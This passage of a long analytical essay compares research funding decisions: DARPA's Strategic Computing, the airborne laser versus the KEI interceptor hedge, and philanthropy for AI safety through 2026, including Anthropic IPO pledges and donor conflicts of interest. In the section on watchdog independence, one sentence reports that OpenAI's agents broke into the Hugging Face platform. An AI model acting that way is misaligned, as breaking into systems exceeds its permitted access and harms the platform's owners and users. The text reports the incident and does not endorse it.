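The collapse was at first a failure of one kind of computer, though commentators often treat it as the start of a second AI winter. Companies could give up their Lisp machines and keep their expert systems. Federal AI funding was still growing when the market turned. Even excluding Strategic Computing, it nearly tripled between 1984 and 1988. Schwartz made his worst cuts after the collapse, because he thought the research had stalled. The collapse and the cuts had different immediate causes, although disappointment with expert systems contributed to both.

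### Whether the programme was worth a billion dollars

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but produced some remarkable technical successes. In their view, it failed to connect its parts. Separate projects produced useful chips, computers and programs, but few of these became part of a working application. The land vehicle supports this view, while the Navy's system shows that the problem was not inevitable.

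The National Research Council called the returns on federal support for AI since the 1960s "clearly enormous", including the training of researchers and the commercial use of speech recognition and expert systems. It acknowledged that the benefits were difficult to measure, so this is an informed opinion rather than a calculation. It was less positive about Strategic Computing, noting that contractors struggled to meet the main milestones and that this hindered the growth of an AI industry.

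DARPA said that DART, a logistics planner that American forces used to schedule the transport of people and supplies in the Gulf War of 1991, had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. Faster planning in a large war could well save a lot of money, but DARPA was assessing its own spending, and the claim depends on an estimate of what the same transport would have cost without DART. Even if the claim is right, it supports patient funding of AI research more than it supports Strategic Computing, which had promised Congress other products.

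### Safety and the critics

Strategic Computing had no identifiable budget for making its military AI safe or reliable. The National Research Council listed four main goals for the programme: better machine intelligence and faster computers, the transfer of technology to industry, the training of researchers, and shared facilities. Roland and Shiman's account of the vehicle and the budgets mentions no project to study how such systems might fail in combat. Contractors may have done some of this work while building their systems. The closest work in the early plans was research on gallium arsenide chips that could survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which DARPA transferred to the missile defence programme in 1984.

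Engineers tested whether the systems worked, but a demonstration on a familiar road cannot show how a vehicle will respond to something unexpected. Secrecy also made checking harder. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed an expert system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* without seeing the classified information it would use, so they had to work with invented data and guess what the real data looked like. The Navy took the system on a six-month deployment in 1986.

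Safety research was lacking despite warnings. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of discussions among researchers at a Xerox laboratory in California, argued from the start that AI was too unreliable to control weapons. Its members expected the scouting vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked how a computer would recognise friendly soldiers or children in its path. Two members of the Pentagon's scientific advisory panel also had doubts. Robert Everett, who had helped develop America's computerised air defences, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for one of IBM's most important computers, feared that a generation of bright young scientists would waste their efforts on problems that were not ready to be solved.

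None of these critics controlled any money, and the computer professionals asked DARPA not to build the weapons, which gave it no safety project to fund. According to Roland and Shiman, their opposition even raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, where the machines that the critics feared appealed to officers.

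## The airborne laser against rocket interceptors, 1996 to 2012

DARPA had promised Congress particular AI applications and then had trouble delivering them. Twenty years later, another Pentagon body, the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), planned more cautiously for an unproven weapon. While it developed an aircraft-mounted laser to shoot down missiles, it also paid for a rocket that could do the same job, and it set tests to help it choose between them. The rocket was a hedge, a second programme funded in case the first one fails. In spring 2009, before either had reached its deciding test, Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the rocket and reduced the laser to a research project.

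### Hitting a missile while its engine burns

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes after launch, according to *Missile Defense* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. During this boost phase, the missile is fairly slow, its hot exhaust makes it easy to see, and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. A defender who misses still has time to try again, because the warhead coasts through space for about 20 minutes. The main difficulty is getting a weapon close enough to the launch site to act during the boost phase.

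The Air Force's answer was a chemical laser in a Boeing 747, which was supposed to work in four steps:

1. Infrared sensors on the aircraft detect the missile's exhaust.
2. Low-power lasers track the missile and measure how the air between it and the aircraft distorts light.
3. The aircraft's optics reshape the main beam to cancel that distortion.
4. The main laser, powered by a reaction between oxygen and iodine, heats the missile's skin until a fuel tank ruptures.

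The Kinetic Energy Interceptor (KEI) was more conventional. A fast rocket would carry a small "kill vehicle" into the missile's path, where it would destroy the missile by colliding with it. The United States had been working on such interceptors since the early 1980s, with mixed results. KEI's particular problem was speed, because it had to catch a missile that was still accelerating away.

### The laser's promises and results

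When the laser programme began in 1996, the Air Force expected to spend $2.5 billion on development and have the weapon in service in 2006, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002). The first attempt to shoot down a missile was due in 2002 but was later rescheduled for 2008, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Later estimates came from GAO's *Uncertainties Remain Concerning the Airborne Laser's Cost and Military Utility* (2004), Orszag (2007), who directed the Congressional Budget Office, and GAO's *Assessments of Major Weapon Programs* (2009).

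| Year of estimate | Cost | Shoot-down test due | Ready for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $2.5 billion to develop | 2002 | 2006 |
| 2001 | $3.7 billion to develop | Not given | 2010 |
| 2004 | $2 billion for the main contract, up from $1 billion in 1996 | No fixed date | Not given |
| 2006 | Not given | 2008 | Not given |
| 2007 | Another $24 billion to $36 billion to finish development, buy seven more aircraft and operate them for 20 years | 2009 | 2016 or 2017 |
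| 2009 | $8.2 billion from the start through 2013 | 2009 | No date |
| Outcome | About $5.3 billion spent | February 2010 | Never |

The costs cover different things, so they do not form a single series. But costs rose in every like-for-like comparison, and the planned date for using the weapon slipped by about ten years during the programme's first eleven years.

Congress kept funding the laser while this happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Airborne Laser (ABL)* lists annual appropriations that rose from $54 million in 1997 to $276 million in 1999 and $610 million in 2004. In 2001 and 2002 Congress appropriated about $159 million more than the Pentagon had requested. The appropriation fell to $455 million in 2006, then reached a record $632 million in 2007. Support weakened only after that, when defence bills in the House and the Senate each cut at least $200 million from the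 $549 million requested for 2008.

GAO blamed much of the early trouble on rapid prototyping. The Air Force had begun assembling the aircraft before it had tested all the parts, so engineers had to redo finished work when a part failed. The laser was also heavier than planned. The original design called for 14 modules weighing 175,000 pounds together, but the first six alone weighed at least 180,000. The prototype flew with six, and critics expected that a weaker laser would have to fly closer to its target.

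In 2004 MDA, which had taken over the programme, dropped its fixed schedule and postponed buying a second aircraft until the first had demonstrated its capabilities. This seems to have helped. In 2008 a GAO official told senators that a five-year development had become a 13-year one. MDA's director, Trey Obering, replied that recent spending was within its limits and that the programme had met its milestones for two and a half years (*GAO Says Airborne Laser Costs Up Markedly*, Satellite Today, 2008). GAO's figures partly support him, since the cost estimate through 2013 fell by about 1% between August 2007 and July 2008.

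### How the hedge was supposed to work

When the KEI programme started in 2003, MDA officials spoke of a common interceptor that could do several jobs. Such a weapon had become legally possible the year before, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. MDA did not at first present KEI as a replacement for the laser. But it asked for six times as much money for this technology in fiscal 2004, and the Congressional Research Service saw the request as perhaps the first sign of doubts about the laser. As both schedules slipped, Obering said the two weapons were in a "flyoff".

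MDA planned to choose either the airborne laser or KEI, according to Satellite Today's *GAO Says Airborne Laser, Kinetic Interceptor, Costs Not Fully Tallied* (2007). It divided the work into "knowledge points", tests that a programme had to pass before going further. The laser passed early ones by firing its main beam on the ground in November 2004 and later by demonstrating its tracking laser. The deciding tests were to be a flight of KEI's booster rocket in 2008 and an attempt to shoot down a missile with the laser in 2009. Obering told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the laser had priority because it was more flexible, and that KEI would take over if the laser failed.

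Setting the tests in advance was sensible, because it gave MDA a reason to stop that did not depend on anyone's enthusiasm. But the tests could only show whether the machines worked. GAO found that MDA's comparison of the weapons assumed that each would perform as hoped and left out the cost of setting up and running bases. The Pentagon also refused to commit to full lifetime cost estimates at each decision point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fresh Look* reported that Paul Francis of GAO called the shoot-down "a crucial first question" that could not by itself justify putting the laser into service. Nobody had to wait for a test to study whether the Air Force could afford the aircraft and keep them near enough to an enemy's launch sites.

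KEI was also cut back too far to serve as a hedge against the laser failing. When MDA had to reduce its budget for fiscal 2006, Obering took $800 million from KEI's planned funding and told Congress that he had decided to accept more risk there. In April 2007 MDA cut the programme back to the booster and postponed the kill vehicle, launcher and fire control system. If the laser had failed in 2009, MDA would have had at best a tested booster without a kill vehicle.

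At the same time, MDA expanded the finished KEI's mission from intercepting missiles in the boost phase alone to also intercepting them as they coasted through space. Obering's successor, O'Reilly (2009), told Congress that KEI's development time had grown from five and a half years to between 12 and 14, its development cost from $4.6 billion to $8.9 billion, and the price of each interceptor from $25 million to more than $50 million. He mainly blamed affordability and the government's growing requirements, not the contractor, Northrop Grumman. Parts also failed in ground tests, and the booster flight slipped by about a year, so by early 2009 both deciding tests were due in the same three months.

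### The 2009 decision

Gates announced his proposals in April 2009, and the detailed budget followed in May. He cancelled the second laser aircraft and kept the first for research. He ended KEI and the Multiple Kill Vehicle, a device for hitting several objects with one interceptor. He also stopped the main defence against intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, at 30 interceptors instead of 44. Arms Control Association (2009) compared the research budgets:

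| Programme | 2009 appropriation ($ million) | 2010 request ($ million) | Change ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne laser | 401 | 187 | −214 |
| KEI | 385 | 0 | −385 |
| Multiple Kill Vehicle | 283 | 0 | −283 |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense | 1,507 | 983 | −525 |
| THAAD | 753 | 665 | −88 |
| Aegis, including SM-3 | 1,114 | 1,691 | +577 |

THAAD is a truck-mounted system that hits shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight. The SM-3 is an interceptor fired from ships with the Navy's Aegis radar system. THAAD's apparent loss is misleading, because the 2010 request also included $420 million in a separate procurement budget to buy THAAD equipment. In all, Gates added $700 million for THAAD and SM-3, plus $200 million over three years to equip six more Aegis ships.

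The two boost-phase programmes therefore lost about $600 million compared with the year before, and the systems already working gained somewhat more than that. The later savings were potentially much larger, because KEI had completed only 15% of its $8.9 billion of contracted work, and most of Orszag's estimate of $24 billion to $36 billion was for laser aircraft that the Air Force would now never buy.

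This was only partly crowding out, because Gates's objections to the laser would have applied under a larger budget too. But one department made both decisions within one shrinking budget, and Gates said he wanted to spend the money where it would do the most good. THAAD had hit its target in all six attempts, and it was built to stop short- and medium-range missiles, which made up 99% of the 5,900 ballistic missiles outside the United States, NATO, Russia and China.

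His main objection was to how the Air Force would have to use the laser. Satellite Today's *Gates Open To Buying 44 GMD Interceptors* (2009) reported his argument that the job would take about 20 aircraft, which would have to circle almost entirely inside Iran to reach its missiles in time. Unofficial estimates put the price of each aircraft at more than $1 billion. He said much the same about North Korea and China. The reporter found this puzzling, since North Korea's Musudan-ri launch pad was about 1,200 metres from the sea and the laser's range was hundreds of kilometres. The reporter had a point about that site, but Iran is much larger, and the laser could not have reached launch sites deep inside it from beyond the border.

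Wherever it was deployed, the aircraft would also need fighter escorts, tankers and a nearby plant to mix chemicals for the laser. An enemy could wait to launch until the aircraft left to refuel.

Gates gave KEI less attention, saying it "wasn't going anywhere" and that some earlier tests had gone badly. The rocket, about 40 feet long, was also too big for existing Navy ships, and refitting them would have cost billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers pushed to keep troubled defense programs alive*.

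### What the defenders replied

Representative Doug Lamborn asked how the United States would hit missiles in their boost phase with both programmes gone. Gates answered that good defences existed for the later phases. Arms Control Association's *MDA Tests Laser Amid Budget Cutbacks* (2009) noted that MDA had no active programme left that focused on the boost phase. MDA instead asked for $368 million to work on hitting missiles just after their engines stop, a task that a Pentagon advisory board had judged significantly easier.

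The programme's supporters could also complain that the government had not allowed a flight test of the KEI booster. Northrop Grumman offered to fly it by the end of September 2009, and O'Reilly agreed to consider the offer, though he had thought a flight that year very unlikely. A successful flight would have shown that the booster worked, but the kill vehicle and launcher would still have been years away.

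The laser had more prominent supporters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Representative Trent Franks told a hearing that laser technology could be to missile defence "what the computer chip was to the computer industry". Gates said he knew nobody in uniform who thought the laser workable, but the same magazine named General John Corley, the head of Air Combat Command, as someone who did. O'Reilly himself believed that engineers had solved the largest fundamental problem and that a later laser might fit on a smaller aircraft. His view was a good argument for more research, which Gates was still funding, but not for buying more 747s.

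Supporters also pointed out that a laser shot cost about $60,000, whereas an interceptor could cost $500,000 or more than $1 million, according to Satellite Today (2009). That comparison leaves out the cost of the aircraft. Orszag's lowest estimate for buying seven was $12.8 billion, enough for about 250 KEI interceptors even at their increased price.

### A successful test and the end of the programme

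The laser's test slipped again because some of its optics failed. It destroyed a solid-fuelled missile in flight on 3 February 2010 and a liquid-fuelled one on 11 February, off the coast of California. Boeing (2010) said the second test was the first time any system had destroyed a ballistic missile in its boost phase. In *Airborne laser shoots down missile in test, Pentagon says*, Hennigan reported that one analyst thought the success could "erase all doubts in legislators' minds" and restore the funding.

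The budget sent to Congress in the same month as the test still moved the aircraft out of MDA to become a test bed for laser research, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Next for Airborne Laser?*. The test had shown that an airborne laser could destroy a rising missile, which was the question MDA had set in advance. But Gates had cut the programme for a different reason, telling Congress in May 2009 that a useful weapon would need a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful. A beam spreads as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Even ignoring losses in the air, 25 times the power would give only five times the range.

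Later attempts to shoot down missiles in 2010 failed. Riki Ellison, who led a missile defence lobby group, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Test fails for airborne laser designed to shoot down missiles* (2010) that a complex system was bound to have problems and that no other country had the technology. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in December 2011, sent the aircraft to a storage yard in Arizona the following February, and scrapped it in 2014, according to the Air Force Test Center's *February 3, 2010* and the Arizona Daily Star.

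The programmes that gained in 2009 did not keep all their advantages. In early 2012 the Pentagon cut its planned THAAD purchases for the next five years from 333 interceptors to 180, according to the Arms Control Association's *Airborne Laser Mothballed*. Interest in boost-phase interception also returned. In the defence act for fiscal 2019, about nine years after Gates cancelled the last boost-phase interceptor, Congress ordered MDA to start developing one that could be launched from aircraft or ships, according to CSIS (2022).

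## Donors to AI safety research, 2015 to 2026

The Pentagon paid for the airborne laser, the rival rocket and its working missile defences out of one budget, so cutting one could release money for another. Donors to AI safety research choose between it and other causes, such as malaria or animal welfare, and have no capability programme to protect. Excitement about AI affects them mainly through their wealth, because most of the largest donors made their fortunes in technology, and the newest fortunes belong to people who build AI models.

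Many of the figures for individual donors come from a dataset published in July 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. It contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 itemised grants worth about $764 million. Some of the amounts listed as grants are payments and others are commitments or programme budgets, which complicates nearly every comparison between funders.

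### Open Philanthropy and the grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest donor for most of the period. It mainly gave away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple's early gifts included $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The table shows how giving grew from there, alongside grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

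| Year | Open Philanthropy, AI safety ($ million) | SFF, all grants ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | Not yet active |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Not yet active |
| 2017 | 43.2 | Not yet active |
| 2020 | No figure | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 81.7 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | No figure | 18.1 |
| 2023 | About 46 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 28 to 50 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | No figure | 34.9 |

The 2024 figure is a range because two sources give different amounts. The dataset's compiler found about $28 million in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, while Open Philanthropy reported about $50 million. SFF's totals include some projects outside AI.

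Most of the jump in 2017 came from one $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay it over three years, so the 2017 figure measures money committed, not money spent that year. Without the grant, the total would have been about $13 million, still twice the 2016 figure.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on safety or capability research. The dataset includes the grant in Open Philanthropy's annual safety total but appears to classify it as capability funding in the itemised list. Both classifications are defensible. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over a laboratory that talked a great deal about safety, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The grant can explain little of OpenAI's growth, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company only two years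 later, but it is open to the criticism that safety money helped to launch a leading capability company.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million over two years to a new centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University. It also gave $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022 to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users.

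Open Philanthropy's annual funding for AI safety research grew almost seventyfold between 2015 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released and without any major AI accident. These donors acted on a forecast, which counts against the idea that safety money only arrives after a scare. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, sought more money for reactor safety only after an embarrassing newspaper story.

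### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly gained another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good. Between February and August the fund made named grants to AI safety worth $18.7 million. One estimate of its total AI safety grants, including unnamed ones, is about $32 million. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Promised grants went unpaid, and some recipients had to return money they had already received.

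The dataset's compiler overstates the loss to AI safety by comparing the $18.7 million with a launch pledge of about $160 million and calling the gap the clearest warning of the era. The $160 million matches the total that the fund said in September 2022 it had committed to all its causes, including pandemic prevention, so most of it was never meant for AI. AI safety groups lost the grants that the fund had approved but not paid, plus whatever they had to give back, and neither figure measures that loss.

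FTX failed because of fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, not a loss of confidence in AI. Its failure is therefore evidence about the risk of depending on one donor, rather than about how safety funding changes when AI hype collapses. Redwood had accepted $6.6 million from the fund in July 2022, but it also had money from Open Philanthropy. Groups that had hired staff based only on a promise from FTX had no other funder to rely on.

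### Growth after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so public interest in AI took off just as the field lost a major donor. Grants for AI governance (work on policy and institutions) rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. They had already nearly tripled in 2022, from $3.6 million to $10.3 million, although ChatGPT was public for only the last month of that year.

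The largest donors responded in different ways. SFF more than doubled its giving in 2023 and then cut it by over 40% in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave less in 2023 than in 2021. The number of preprints on AI safety, counting each paper once, rose ninefold from 427 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025. Donors cannot have paid for most of that increase. Companies, universities and new government institutes paid for much of the work, and some of the rise may be relabelling, since the count depends on the words in titles and abstracts.

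Open Philanthropy's giving was lower partly because it lacked people to choose the grants. Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical safety grants, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2025), recalled that he also struggled to find worthy applications when he advised SFF in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and by 2025 many good projects were growing beyond what the fund could support.

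At different times, a shortage of good projects, of people to assess them, or of money limited donor funding. Doubling the budget in 2021 would probably have funded weaker projects, but by 2025 extra money could have gone to strong ones.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy requested proposals for technical AI safety research and announced $40 million to fund them. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* opens with the prediction that the year would bring the most capable AI system in history, and that this might happen several times. It also notes that many developers expected human-level AI within a decade. This fits the idea that excitement about AI raises safety funding too.

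By 2026 the amounts on offer were much larger. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, published that March, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion a year, each of them would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. Hazell was writing partly to recruit more grantmakers, but these figures support his view that more are needed.

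In September Coefficient Giving launched a call for people to found new safety organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that it offered up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. The call's web page, *Project Tailwind*, tells potential founders that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Unlike in 2021, a donor was now trying to create the applicants. It will take a year or more to see how much Coefficient actually pays out. The same is true of SFF, which announced $20 million to $40 million for 2026.

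### Does interpretability have too little money?

The LessWrong dataset is the most detailed public attempt to compare donors' money with research. Each entry has a source and a confidence rating, and each grant has a research area where the compiler could identify one. The compiler also counted preprints in 23 areas by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The itemised grants divide as follows:

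| Type of funder | Total ($ million) | Largest entries ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 415 | Open Philanthropy 177, SFF 144, Future of Life Institute 39 |
| Governments | 339 | UK AI Security Institute 159, UK research agency ARIA 74 |
| Companies | 9 | An industry AI safety fund, 9 |

The totals are not fully comparable because several government entries are multi-year budgets that had not necessarily been spent, including £100 million in Britain and 50 million Canadian dollars in Canada. The compiler concludes that governments overtook donors in about 2023. This may be true of announced funding, but the totals do not establish it for spending.

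The list of grants is far from complete. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants add up to $177 million but its annual totals to about $305 million, so roughly $128 million of its giving is missing from the list. For the smaller Long-Term Future Fund, the individual grants add up to $6.4 million and the annual totals to $3.6 million, so at least one figure is wrong. The compiler acknowledges that recent years have more events partly because there was more to find online, and that broad keywords catch papers that have little to do with safety.

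The dataset's most striking result is that research attention to interpretability runs about 37 times ahead of its funding. The calculation compares the papers per dollar in one area with the average for the whole field:

gap = (papers in the area ÷ grants to the area) ÷ (all papers ÷ all grants)

Interpretability had only $1.04 million in itemised grants, while the number of preprints grew from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The resulting gap is 36.9.

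Interpretability's number of papers per dollar is sensitive to missing funding data because its recorded funding is so small. To match the field's average, interpretability would need 36.9 times its recorded funding, or about $38 million. Adding the missing money to the field's total as well raises that figure to about $40 million. If the dataset omits that much interpretability spending over the decade, the gap disappears.

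The dataset almost certainly understates spending on interpretability, because it counts grants, and AI companies pay for much of the best-known work out of their own budgets. Anthropic published a large study of the concepts inside one of its models in May 2024, and Google DeepMind released a public set of interpretability tools two months later. A company that employed 20 interpretability researchers at $1 million each per year, including computing, would spend $40 million on them in two years. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors for interpretability, which the dataset lists separately from grants. Some of Open Philanthropy's missing $128 million probably went to interpretability as well.

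The paper count is also questionable because the search terms include "probing". Linguists and other scientists use this technique, which tests what information a network contains, for reasons unrelated to safety. Universities pay many of these authors' salaries.

Interpretability is therefore not starved of money, but donors have given few grants specifically for it, so the field relies on companies that can reassign the researchers when priorities change. Governance funding is high relative to the number of papers in the dataset, but this comparison calls for the same caution. Policy groups write briefings for officials and seldom publish preprints, so counting preprints will always make them look expensive.

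### Wealth that rises and falls with AI shares

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a record valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the same pledges at $112 billion. Although the founders had promised nothing new, the value of their pledges nearly tripled in about nine months because investors expected more from AI.

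The founders' pledges are only one part of the expected money. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch of what might come from the company and its staff:

| Source | Estimated value | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share | Founders keep voluntary promises |
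| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | The fund, which received 5% of the company's shares, chooses recipients |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Employees donate the shares |
| Company matching | About $53 billion | Employees donate first |

TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion covers the last three rows. The founders' pledges exceed the employees' $23 billion, so most of the founders' money would be in addition to it. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that long-serving employees give.

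Hardly any of this had reached a charity by early December 2026. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The Swedish business site Dagens PS notes in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* that the founders can also revoke their promises, and that the shares had fallen below the listing price within days. A fall from $95 to $83 a share means a loss of about $10 billion for the Public Benefit Fund, or 13 times the combined value of all the grants in the LessWrong dataset.

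Most of the money may also go to causes other than AI safety research. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Charities that send cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are preparing for donations. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its own commitment to GiveWell, which mainly funds global health, to $1 billion.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. OpenAI has since postponed its listing. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive first wants to be able to make confident claims about the safety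 of its models. Still, if only half the money arrived and AI safety got 2% of it, that would be $400 million a year, about as much as the "hundreds of millions" Hazell gives for the whole field in early 2026.

The expectation of more money is already affecting decisions. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued in December 2025 that if charities would soon have plenty of money, a donation was worth more now than later. His argument is a reason for small donors to give early. Others could just as reasonably give nothing because they expect billionaires to fund the work, and a charity that relies on such donors would be short of money for a year before the new funding arrives.

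A fall in AI share prices would then reduce both the new pledges and the older donors' fortunes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that an AI model had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI too. Moskovitz's known direct exposure was small in November 2025. Forbes India estimated that he and Tuna had about $21 billion, including their foundation's assets, and valued their Anthropic stake at about $500 million. But the stake will have grown since, and hopes for AI support the price of most large technology shares.

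If the shares fell 80% from their listing price, the founders' pledges would still be worth about $22 billion, many times what donors have spent on AI safety in total, so a crash need not shrink the field below its present size. The danger is to organisations that expand before they receive the money. A group that signs leases and hires fifty people because it has been pledged shares would be in much the same trouble as one that relied on FTX in 2022, although Kaufman argues that recipients would at least not have to return donations that came from honestly earned shares.

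Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter, because safety funding is worth less if AI progress has stalled. That would be true if share prices fell because the technology had stopped improving. But they could also fall because competition had lowered the price of AI services, or because a government had shut one company down. Models would then keep getting more capable while the money to study them disappeared.

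### Will recipients criticise Anthropic?

Some of the groups likely to receive Anthropic money may also have to review the company's safety claims. Its safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review such claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. He has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviews. A charity that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore meet the policy's requirement while depending on donations from people who own them.

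Transformer quotes a forum comment predicting that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". These donors can influence the field without giving any instructions. If they prefer groups whose ideas do not slow their company down, those groups will grow faster than the rest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone does not prove this, since a donor may also think a campaign is ineffective or badly run. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

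Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly, Tuna told Forbes India, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They cannot gain personally from a rise in Anthropic's share price, but their philanthropy can, so a finding that damaged Anthropic could still reduce the money available for grants.

Supporters of the present arrangement can cite critical work by groups with such funding. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that SaferAI has nevertheless issued three downgrades, but argues that this output is irrelevant, because a medical institute with similar links to a drug company would have to disclose them however harsh its findings. SaferAI has published no policy on conflicts of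 interest.

Redwood was one of two outside groups that investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in 2026. Stan reports that Redwood relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose founders own no part of OpenAI. The investigation is therefore weaker evidence of Redwood's independence than an equally thorough investigation of Anthropic would be.

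Disclosure would take little effort and would help readers judge a review, but it would not replace funding from people with no stake in the result. Funding from small donors or governments, or long grants that a donor cannot withdraw, would make it easier for a group to publish bad news, though governments have political interests of their own.

### Start-ups that sell safety

Investors have also funded companies with "safe" or "safety" in their name or their pitch. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the largest, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in 2025, several times the LessWrong dataset's total for all grants since 2005. At its launch, the company said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

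Safe Superintelligence's money cannot count as safety funding without further evidence, because building a superintelligence is capability research by any ordinary definition. But it is not clear that the company is merely relabelling capability research as safety work. Sutskever had helped to lead a safety team at OpenAI, and the founders may sincerely believe that only the builders of such a system can make it safe. An outsider would need to know what the staff work on to classify the spending, and the company has published very little about that.

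The dataset's compiler lists about $268 million in investment in five smaller companies and keeps it separate from grants, because investors expect a return:

| Company | Raised ($ million) | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 108.5 | Securing customers' AI systems |
| Goodfire | 50 | Interpretability |
| HiddenLayer | 50 | Detecting attacks on AI models |
| Gray Swan | 40 | Testing and defending AI models |
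| Lakera | 20 | Blocking inputs that trick AI models |

Two-thirds of the money went to the cybersecurity companies Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which mainly protect customers' AI systems from attackers. Most donors to AI safety worry instead about harm that the systems themselves might do. These concerns overlap, since an attacker who takes control of a powerful model can do great damage with it. But a business that cared only about profit would buy this protection anyway, just as it buys antivirus software. Palo Alto Networks, also a cybersecurity company, bought Protect AI for $634.5 million.

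None of the five is a strict case of relabelling, because they are new companies, and the security firms mostly describe what they sell as security. The relabelling happens when someone includes their funding in an "AI safety" total and cites it as evidence of how seriously society takes the risk of losing control of AI.

Investment in Goodfire is harder to classify as safety funding. The company's research could help detect models that deceive their users, a long-standing aim of safety researchers, but its customers can use the same tools to improve a model's performance. Its investors may be paying for either use. Unlike donors to a charity, they also have a financial claim on the company, and if improving models sells better than auditing them, its research is likely to shift towards improving them.

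### Critics who say there is too much money

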